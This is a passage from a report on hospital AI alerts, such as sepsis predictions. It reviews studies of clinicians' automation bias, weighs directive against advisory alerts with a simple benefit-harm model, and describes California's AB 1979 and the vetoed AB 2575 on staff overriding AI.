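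A low cancellation rate for a default is weak evidence that staff agree with it, because staff who don't notice the default also leave it in place. The hospital therefore also has to check a sample of the orders that nobody changed. A low override rate for a hard stop may mean that staff gave up on orders they should have pursued, so the hospital also has to check whether patients whose orders were blocked got the treatment they needed.

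### From fixed rules to predictions

The warfarin alert depended on whether the patient had orders for both drugs, which the prescriber could check. The prescriber then only had to judge whether the patient needed both. With a sepsis prediction, staff must also judge whether the patient has sepsis, and they may be unable to see what produced the score. Automation bias makes this harder, because staff may accept the score even when their own evidence contradicts it.

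Some of these findings also apply to alerts from prediction models. Orders in the warfarin trial stalled because people got distracted, which will happen whether a rule or a model blocks the order. Staff will also work around these alerts, and that could do more damage because a prediction model depends on what they enter in the record. A false entry made to avoid one alert could also distort the patient's risk score.

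The size of the benefit does not carry over from a drug-interaction alert to a sepsis score. A fixed rule about two drugs identifies the same combination at every hospital, while the positive predictive value (PPV) of a sepsis score changes with the patients and the threshold. Exceptions are also harder to write for a black-box model. The designers of the warfarin alert could name a situation in which both drugs made sense, but nobody can list in advance all the harmless combinations of data that might produce a high score.

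Hard stops are also poorly suited to predictions of sepsis or deterioration. They work best for preventing a harmful action that staff are about to take, whereas a sepsis alert is usually meant to get staff to start tests or treatment. A hospital could lock the patient's chart until somebody responds, but that might delay the care the alert is meant to speed up. A default is a more natural choice, though staff are less likely to notice it than a hard stop.

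In the imaginary hospital described earlier, a sepsis system flags 135 patients, 95 of whom do not have sepsis. If the system ordered something for all 135 and physicians cancelled 10% of the orders, slightly more than in the palliative care trial, they would cancel 13 or 14. Even if they cancelled only orders for patients without sepsis, more than 80 of those patients would still get whatever the system had ordered. Physicians might cancel more sepsis orders than palliative care orders, but to protect every patient without sepsis, they would have to cancel the orders for all 95, about 70% of the total.

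How much a wrong alert matters depends on what is ordered automatically. A palliative care specialist who meets a wrongly flagged patient can decide that nothing more is needed, and a normal lactate result can reassure staff after a false alarm. Both orders provide more information and leave the next decision to a person. But fluids and antibiotics have already had their effect by the time anyone discovers that the prediction was wrong. The trials of default consultations therefore give some support to automatic orders for an assessment, but none to automatic treatment.

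## Do staff notice when an AI alert is wrong?

Doctors usually notice badly wrong AI advice when they have time to examine the patient. They are much worse at noticing wrong advice that is plausible, and an explanation often doesn't help. A right to override therefore protects patients from only some wrong alerts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using automated systems act on wrong advice and also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A right to override doesn't help with the missed problems, because when a system misses a patient with sepsis, there is no alert for the nurse to override. The nurse may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance and watch that patient less closely.

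Staff can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct alerts. Telling them to be more sceptical will probably reduce automation bias but lead them to dismiss more correct alerts, unless they also get better at telling correct alerts from wrong ones. A useful experiment therefore has to include both.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on computer output, existed in hospitals before today's AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. In another study, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

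### Safe and unsafe doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription.

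The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors believed that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

The doctors rated their agreement with each recommendation on a five-point scale, then said whether they would stop it if the system were about to give the doses automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have let about 13 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

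The paper's abstract gives more favourable figures: doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. However, the 92% includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% does not. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting these requests in both figures would show a smaller gap.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, probably far more than any hospital would tolerate. Suppose instead that 100 in every 1,000 were unsafe and doctors stopped them at the same rates.

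| | Doctor stops it | Doctor lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe dose | 261 | 639 | 900 |
| Total | 344 | 656 | 1,000 |

With the doctors' checks, under 3% of the doses that go ahead would be unsafe, down from 10%. But about three in four of the doses the doctors stopped would have been safe. Stopping a safe dose takes time, though it is not always a mistake, because the doctor may have an equally good one in mind.

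Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. With these requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Junior doctors may therefore be about as safe as senior ones if someone is available to ask, but that is less certain at night.

The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague by having the nurse follow a script after one of the unsafe recommendations. The nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. In Adam Hart's case, the pressure came from a supervisor, who may be harder to resist than a nurse with no authority over the doctor.

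### Disagreeing with a dose and stopping it

The researchers asked doctors separately whether they agreed with a dose and whether they would stop it, because a doctor may dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or noradrenaline for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 of the doctors in more detail in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. When the AI's advice was safe, these doctors' final fluid dose differed from it by an average of 171 millilitres an hour. Yet the full group of 38 would have allowed 71% of the safe recommendations to go ahead. Doctors were probably willing to let the system give some doses they would not have prescribed.

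If a hospital lets staff override an alert only when following it would be unsafe, they only have to judge whether the recommended action is unsafe, not whether it is best for the patient. Many mediocre recommendations could pass that test, so when staff don't override an alert, it shows only that they tolerated the recommendation.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation could in theory reveal that an AI reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions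 with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points and explanations did not restore it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations should have helped because they showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

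Eye-tracking data from the simulated ward show that doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. But they did not look significantly more at the four explanations on the screen, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They may simply have recognised an absurd dose. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest increase in attention to the explanations. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much they had looked at them, so a hospital should not rely on a satisfaction survey to show that explanations work.

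Other experiments have found that the prediction helps and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with explanations as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

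Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with citations, and to judge whether each cited source supported the model's answer.

The model raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. With its help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

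The researchers did not randomly vary the citations, so a doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The numbers are also small. But the same problem could easily arise with a sepsis alert that lists the reasons for its score. A patient may really have a fast heart rate and a high temperature, but from a cause other than sepsis, so checking that the reasons are true doesn't establish that the alert is right.

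### Wrong advice from language models

The clearest randomised test of how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations, and the other got recommendations with errors deliberately inserted for three of the six cases.

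Physicians who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, so if the harm came only from the three with flawed advice, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

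Some of that loss may not be automation bias. No group worked without AI, so even a physician who recognised and ignored the bad advice would have lacked the help the other group received. Jabbour's experiment did have a no-AI baseline, as did a simulated study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In both, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

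The researchers planted the errors to see what physicians do when advice is wrong. That question remains for newer models, which make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o but still make some.

Doctors using language models also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked questions that would produce them.

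Chanda and colleagues measured rejection more directly. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases. Doctors resisted wrong advice at almost the same rate, 64.6%. This means they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about a third of the time, and followed wrong advice about as often.

### What changes how much staff rely on AI

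Experience helps staff notice when an AI alert is wrong, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

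The ten correct suggestions at the start may matter for hospital alerts. Staff who have seen a system get everything right have reason to trust it, whereas most sepsis alerts are false, so staff learn to expect false ones. Automation bias is probably a greater danger with accurate systems, while staff are probably more likely to reject good advice from inaccurate ones. A hospital that improves its alerts may therefore need to watch more closely for staff who have stopped checking them.

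Workload probably makes staff less likely to check alerts, but these experiments barely tested this. Doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure and took more than five minutes per patient on average. According to the review of medical education, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A nurse with six patients and an unexplained sepsis score has little time to check the score and no easy way to do it.

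Hospitals could ask staff to record their own view before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

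In this trial, the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so following its advice usually helped. The trial wasn't designed to test whether physicians resist wrong advice, so it doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. Scores for diagnosis and next steps still fell in 12 cases after physicians who had answered first consulted the AI. The doctors in Chanda's study also answered first but abandoned some correct answers. Forming an initial view doesn't reliably protect against bad advice, but recording it lets a hospital see when the AI changed someone's mind.

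Physicians can also influence the AI when they give their diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% when the AI did. A second opinion from an AI that has seen the physician's diagnoses is therefore less useful than it appears. Epic's original sepsis model had a similar weakness, because it used doctors' orders, which already reflected their suspicions.

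Knowing how often a tool is wrong helps staff decide how much to check it, but doesn't tell them which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, tested an overall accuracy figure together with case-by-case warnings. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models.

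Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is encouraging, but the trial can't show which of the two made the difference. A green light on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models can miss the same things.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that staff need to notice its mistakes. In a 2025 colonoscopy study, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the decline, and finding growths on a video is very different from judging whether a patient has sepsis. The result is therefore weak evidence that sepsis alerts harm bedside skills, but it is a good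 reason to check how staff perform without AI.

### From experiments to wards

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Such studies can show that wrong advice changes decisions, because researchers control the advice and know the right answer, but they can't show how often this will happen on a ward. Ward staff have less time and more interruptions, which should make them miss more errors, but they can also examine the patient and talk to colleagues. Hart objected to the fluids because he saw a catheter, which a written case might not have mentioned.

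The frequency of errors also differs between studies and hospital work. Participants may become suspicious when they see a wrong answer in every second or third case, while staff who see one a month may stop checking for them. The unsafe doses in the simulated ward were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors stopped.

A trial with real patients found less sign of deference than the experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so physicians did not seem to be copying the chatbot. But the comparison could not show whether they rejected its mistakes or paid little attention to it.

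There is least evidence about bedside nurses, who receive many of the alerts. The main experiments tested doctors, plus the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in Jabbour's survey. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found only two reports that evaluated nurses working with such systems in live care. Interviews can't replace that evidence, since the critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* discussed imagined scenarios, and 92.1% had rarely or never used AI for clinical problems in intensive care.

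Participants in these experiments could also reject the AI's advice without risking their jobs. The results therefore measure whether clinicians notice a mistake more than whether they would act on it if that meant breaking a hospital rule. Melissa Beebe, for example, was sure that the sepsis alert was wrong but drew the blood anyway.

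## Should an alert ever direct staff?

When a hospital makes an alert directive, it decides in advance that staff should act on the alert even if they disagree with it. This can be the right policy even though a nurse at the bedside often has information that the software lacks. Whether it is right depends on how often staff are right when they disagree, and on how much harm the required action does when the alert is wrong.

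Few people openly argue that software should overrule a nurse or doctor. Even the hospitals that oppose a legal right to override alerts say their clinicians already make the decisions. Anyone arguing that alerts should direct staff has to build the case from hospitals' worries about bad overrides and evidence on the patients whom staff miss.

### The case for direction

A nurse who finds a patient without a pulse must start chest compressions straight away, and nobody sees that rule as an insult to the nurse's judgement. Sepsis can also become deadly within hours, so a hospital might want staff to take the first steps before debating the diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect, because a nurse can confirm a missing pulse in seconds, whereas a sepsis alert is a prediction that is usually wrong. The evidence that each hour of delay in treatment increases deaths is also weaker than it looks.

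A better argument concerns patients whose illness nobody has noticed. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, interviews Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association (ANA). Goettl describes a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. Only the last reading sets off an alarm. A model could follow the whole trend and connect it with a borderline fever, one bout of vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

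Goettl didn't argue that staff should have to obey such a model. But an alert helps most when the illness is hard to recognise, which is also when staff may be most inclined to dismiss it, as clinicians at Johns Hopkins were. If staff are allowed to ignore any alert that conflicts with their own impression, alerts will do least for the patients whose illness staff would otherwise miss.

Directive alerts could also make care depend less on who is on duty. A newly qualified nurse on a night shift may hesitate to wake a senior doctor over a vague worry. If the hospital requires the call, the nurse doesn't have to justify making it.

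The evidence on protocols only partly supports these arguments. Hard stops have usually led staff to do more of what the hospital wanted. The sepsis alerts in the SCREEN trial also increased orders for fluids, although staff were free to choose the treatment.

Protocols that prescribe the treatment itself have done less well in sepsis. ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, three large randomised trials published in 2014 and 2015, compared a detailed protocol for septic shock with care left to doctors' judgement. None found that the protocol saved lives. But doctors had already recognised that these patients were seriously ill, so the trials did not test whether a protocol would help patients whom staff had overlooked.

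Kaiser Permanente says its deterioration alerts save about 500 lives a year, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Even if the figure is right, the alerts may have saved those patients by informing staff, and requiring them to evaluate every alert may have added little.

Hospitals also worry about losing the power to correct staff. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and others objected to a bill that would have let health workers override software "without review or supervision." The coalition warned that staff could set aside information that might save a patient's life, and that a hospital could become liable for disciplining someone after a harmful override. This is a reasonable argument for reviewing overrides, but a hospital can do that afterwards, so it doesn't show that staff should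 need permission first.

### The case for advice only

Software works from the record, which leaves out much of what staff can see. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, an opinion article by Nogueira and Gleason, describes a home health nurse called Maria, whose monitoring system flagged a man with heart failure because he had gained three pounds and his blood pressure was up. She rushed over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of family cooking. In a hospital, Adam Hart objected to giving fluids because he had noticed a dialysis catheter that made them risky.

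Maria's story is a good argument against changing the man's treatment because of the alert, but not against visiting him. Sudden weight gain can mean that heart failure is causing fluid to build up, and she found out he was well only by seeing him.

The data can also be wrong. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin, are less accurate in people with darker skin. Nogueira and Gleason cite research in which nurses were 48% more likely to record contacting a doctor or other provider in the four hours before a low oxygen level that the device missed. The nurses had apparently noticed a problem while the readings still looked normal. A model that relied on those readings could easily have rated the patient as safe.

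A directive alert is no help when the system misses a patient. One nurse told National Nurses United's magazine that she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis warning going off. If staff get used to acting on instructions, they may be slower to act when no instruction comes. Nursing leaders at a meeting in April 2026 identified the erosion of professional judgement as one risk (American Nurses Association, 2026), although this was their shared opinion and not a measured effect.

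If staff must treat every patient flagged by an alert with low positive predictive value (PPV), many patients will receive treatment they don't need. Compulsion also doesn't prevent alert fatigue. Maria admitted that after three false alarms in a month, she had begun delaying her response to work out whether an alert was real.

Nurses also have a professional duty to use their own judgement. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) quotes the profession's code of ethics, which treats technology as an adjunct to a nurse's knowledge and holds nurses accountable even when a system fails. It seems unfair to hold a nurse accountable for an action the nurse had no power to refuse. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet on a bill the union sponsored, adds that AI systems have no licence to lose and that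 no regulatory board can discipline them.

Patricia Ball Dunlap, a doctoral candidate at the University of Minnesota, points out that nurses who can't tell why an algorithm flagged a patient may struggle to advocate for that patient's safety.

Nurses already carry out many orders they would not have given themselves, and they refuse the ones they consider unsafe. Professional duty therefore supports a right to refuse a harmful treatment much more strongly than a right to skip a harmless check. It also requires nurses to answer for bad overrides.

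Staff may suffer when they act against their own judgement. Moral distress is what people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but a rule or a superior stops them. Melissa Beebe's account of the blood draw fits this description. Hospitals should count this distress as a harm to staff even if the patient is unharmed. But a nurse who overrides an alert will probably suffer too if the patient then dies, and some nurses may prefer a rule that spares them the decision.

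### What nurses told their union

National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed its members about AI from 18 January to 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. This survey was separate from the one of 1,042 nurses described earlier. Half of the respondents said their employer used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the computer's estimate did not match their own assessment.

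The union also asked whether nurses could change the software's results. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes or complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices produced assessments, such as pain scores, from images and sound, 29% said they could not change them.

The union's announcement gives no response rate and no method for selecting participants. Nurses with bad experiences of AI may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for American nurses in general. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the nurse or the computer was right. The 69% figure concerns estimates that hospitals use largely to plan staffing, so it doesn't show how well sepsis alerts work.

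The 40% figure is also easy to misread, because a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to ignore it. The question was about modifying scores, and 40% is a minority, so the figure doesn't support Nogueira and Gleason's claim that most of the surveyed nurses can't override the algorithm. The survey is reasonable evidence that many of the union's members feel unable to correct software they disagree with, but much weaker evidence of how often an alert forces them to act.

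Other surveys suggest that nurses like AI in general more than they like it for clinical decisions. The consulting firm McKinsey reports that 64% of the nurses it surveyed wanted more AI tools in their work. In a March 2024 American Nurses Foundation survey, reported in McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 38% of respondents rated AI as very risky for diagnosis and clinical decision support, but only 18% rated it as very risky for improving productivity.

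### Whose judgement should prevail?

The organisations involved mostly agree that people should make the decisions, but disagree about which people, and about what should happen to someone whose override turns out badly.

In its statement of principles on AI, National Nurses United says that nurses and other clinicians should be free to override AI without the threat of discipline or dismissal, provided the override is within their scope of practice and clinically appropriate. The second condition leaves room for a hospital to argue that a particular override was wrong. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that the union accepts that AI could help its members but objects to how hospitals have used it so far.

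The California Nurses Association, an NNU affiliate, puts the case more bluntly. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense" and accuses corporations of wanting machines to overrule them. The ANA and the American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* are less combative and say that AI should support nurses' judgement without replacing it. The ANA's 2022 statement doesn't address what a nurse should do when a hospital makes an alert compulsory.

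Hospitals use similar language. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) states that clinicians hold full authority over decisions about care. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) quotes a letter in which the American Hospital Association asks for policies that keep clinicians in the decision loop. If clinicians in California already have full authority, a law confirming it would seem to change little. The stronger objection is to the bill's protection from discipline. David Simon of the California association told Capitol Weekly that, as the association reads the bill, a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions." The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

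The American Medical Association (AMA) says that a "qualified human", which it defines as a licensed physician, should be able to override an AI system in medical decisions, with few exceptions (policy reprinted in Tyroch, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*). The AMA also opposes some mandates to use AI, and says that whoever issues a mandate should be liable if it prevents someone from avoiding harm.

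Physicians therefore want for themselves much of what the union wants for nurses. Yet the California Medical Association joined the hospitals in opposing the nurses' bill, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The two positions are consistent if one believes that physicians should be able to overrule both the software and the nurse.

An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB858*, took a middle course by allowing hospital workers to override technology if the patient's physician approved. Beebe described much the same rule at UC Davis. Requiring approval guards against a nurse's mistakes, but a nurse who can't reach the physician still has to follow the software's recommendation.

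### A simple comparison

Suppose a hospital must choose between making staff act on every alert and letting them use their discretion. Five quantities affect which policy is better for patients:

- *p* is the chance that the alert is right, which is its PPV.
- *B* is the benefit of acting on a right alert.
- *H* is the harm of acting on a wrong one.
- *s* is the share of wrong alerts that staff rightly reject.
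- *m* is the share of right alerts that staff wrongly reject.

If staff act on every alert, the average gain per alert is pB − (1 − p)H. If they use discretion, they act on only some of the right alerts and some of the wrong ones, so the average gain is p(1 − m)B − (1 − p)(1 − s)H. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that discretion does better when:

(1 − p) × s × H > p × m × B

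The left side is the harm staff prevent by rejecting wrong alerts, and the right side is the benefit patients lose when staff reject correct ones.

For illustration, let p = 0.3, B = 10, s = 0.6 and m = 0.1. Out of 100 alerts, 30 would be right and 70 wrong. Staff would reject 42 of the wrong alerts and 3 of the right ones. The table compares two actions that a hospital might attach to the alert.

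| | Fluids that could do harm (H = 2) | Low-risk test (H = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per alert | 0.84 | 0.084 |
| Benefit lost per alert | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Better policy | Discretion | Direction |

With these numbers, the two policies are equally good when H is about 0.71, or one-fourteenth of B. Directing staff is therefore better only if acting on a wrong alert does very little harm compared with the good of acting on a right one.

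If everything else stayed the same, direction would be the better choice for the fluids once the alert's PPV rose above about 55%, and for the test once it rose above about 11%. A low PPV is therefore a strong objection to compulsory fluids but a weak one to a compulsory low-risk test.

Discretion is valuable only if staff can tell right alerts from wrong ones. If tired staff rejected half of all alerts at random, s and m would both be 0.5. Even for the fluids, they would prevent 0.70 of harm and lose 1.50 of benefit, so direction would be better than discretion. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. With those rates as s and m, staff would prevent 1.16 of harm and lose 0.87 of benefit for the fluids. Discretion would still be better, but by a smaller margin than in the table. Those doctors were judging extreme doses, so their rates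 are only a rough guide to how staff would judge a sepsis alert.

The model does not account for delay. Staff who have discretion can lose time hesitating over a correct alert, while a nurse directed by an incorrect one may have to find a physician before departing from it. The model also omits the burden of seeking that approval, including the time both people could have spent with other patients.

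It also assumes that staff always do what a directive alert requires. Even in SCREEN, nurses left many alerts without the required acknowledgement. If staff quietly skip the actions they disagree with, a directive alert works much like an advisory one, except that the hospital no longer hears about the disagreements.

B is easy to overestimate. It should include only the benefit that would not have occurred without the alert. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, a correct sepsis alert may add almost nothing.

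### One alert, several actions

The table has two answers for the same alert because each answer concerns a different action. A hospital should therefore set authority separately for each action that might follow an alert, such as examining the patient, calling a physician, drawing blood or giving fluids.

Reassessment is the easiest action to require, because an unneeded examination rarely hurts the patient. Staff also have little basis for rejecting an alert about a patient they haven't recently seen. Examining the patient should help them tell right alerts from wrong ones, and so use discretion about treatment more soundly.

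Treatment with fluids or antibiotics needs much stronger justification, because an unnecessary dose can do harm. A blood test falls in between. It is a minor procedure for most patients, but Beebe's patient had leukaemia and was more vulnerable to infection. Even a requirement that makes sense on average needs exceptions for patients like him.

Directing treatment can still be right when staff can confirm the problem themselves. If a nurse measures a dangerously low blood sugar, a standing instruction to give glucose is sensible because the chance of treating the wrong condition is small and delay could be dangerous. The nurse's measurement triggers the treatment, and a prediction may only have prompted the nurse to check.

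Nurses could object that even a required reassessment takes a lot of time. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse, says a false alert can take him nearly an hour. He is unavailable to other patients during that time, so H should include any harm to them. With enough false alerts, requiring reassessment could do more harm than good. The argument for it therefore depends on keeping alerts few and the paperwork short.

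Nurses also use clinical judgement to decide which patient to see first. If an alert sends a nurse away from someone who is visibly deteriorating, the software has in effect made that decision. This is a strong objection to requiring the nurse to respond personally and immediately to every alert. The objection is weaker if a colleague can do the check or if the nurse can postpone it to see a sicker patient.

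Hospitals might object that letting staff choose whether to treat leaves care as uneven as before. A nurse could glance at the patient, record a reassessment and move on. This will sometimes happen, most likely to patients who look well. But making treatment compulsory to catch those cases would expose every wrongly flagged patient to its risks, and no trial described here has tested whether that would be worthwhile for a sepsis alert.

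Separate rules for each action could also confuse staff. In an emergency, they may not remember that an alert requires an examination but only suggests a blood test. A supervisor may treat the whole protocol as compulsory, as Hart says his charge nurse did. Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. Hospitals that haven't decided who is responsible for a whole tool's errors will probably struggle to set clear rules for each action.

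The hardest problem is that hospitals rarely know the numbers. A hospital can't estimate s or m from its override log unless somebody checks which overrides were right, and the benefit of acting on a sepsis alert is uncertain. A hospital that wanted alerts to direct staff could simply assume a large benefit and a small harm. Until it has measured both, it has better grounds for requiring a brief examination than for requiring treatment, because a mistaken rule about examinations will usually do less damage.

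## What do the law and union contracts say about overriding, and who is liable?

From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 requires California hospitals to take reasonable steps to leave licensed staff free to use their own judgement when an AI alert informs a patient's care. But the state has no law specifically protecting a nurse whose hospital punishes her for overriding the alert. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026 and, on the same day, vetoed AB 2575, which would have added that protection.

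The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575 with the California Labor Federation. Legislators weakened both bills to meet objections from hospitals, physicians and technology companies.

### How AB 1979 changed

An early version of AB 1979, from March, would have stopped hospitals from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) gives the signed text and summaries of the earlier versions.

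| Version | What hospitals would have to do |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2026 | Not use AI for any activity that requires professional judgement |
| 9 April 2026 | Not use AI to replace professional judgement |
| 23 April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on CDS, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| Signed law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

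Physicians objected to the early versions as strongly as hospitals did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) quotes the California Medical Association, which said the bill would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, including software that predicts deterioration, even under a physician's direct supervision. A wider coalition said nobody could tell what "replace" meant. The complaint was fair, because any alert that finds a sick patient sooner does some work that a nurse or doctor would otherwise have done.

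The version of 23 April dealt with that problem by regulating the decision instead of the tool. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), "clinical decision" covered assessing patients, teaching them about their condition and handing them over to other staff. A hospital could have used any alert, provided that a professional had another basis for acting and had actually exercised judgement.

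The signed law requires less than the April version. The hospital now only has to take reasonable steps to ensure that people are able to exercise judgement, not ensure that they do. If a tired doctor approved every recommendation without reading it, the hospital would probably have broken the law under the April version, but under the signed version it could argue that nothing stopped the doctor from disagreeing. This difference matters because doctors in the experiments on automation bias often accepted wrong advice even though they were free to reject it.

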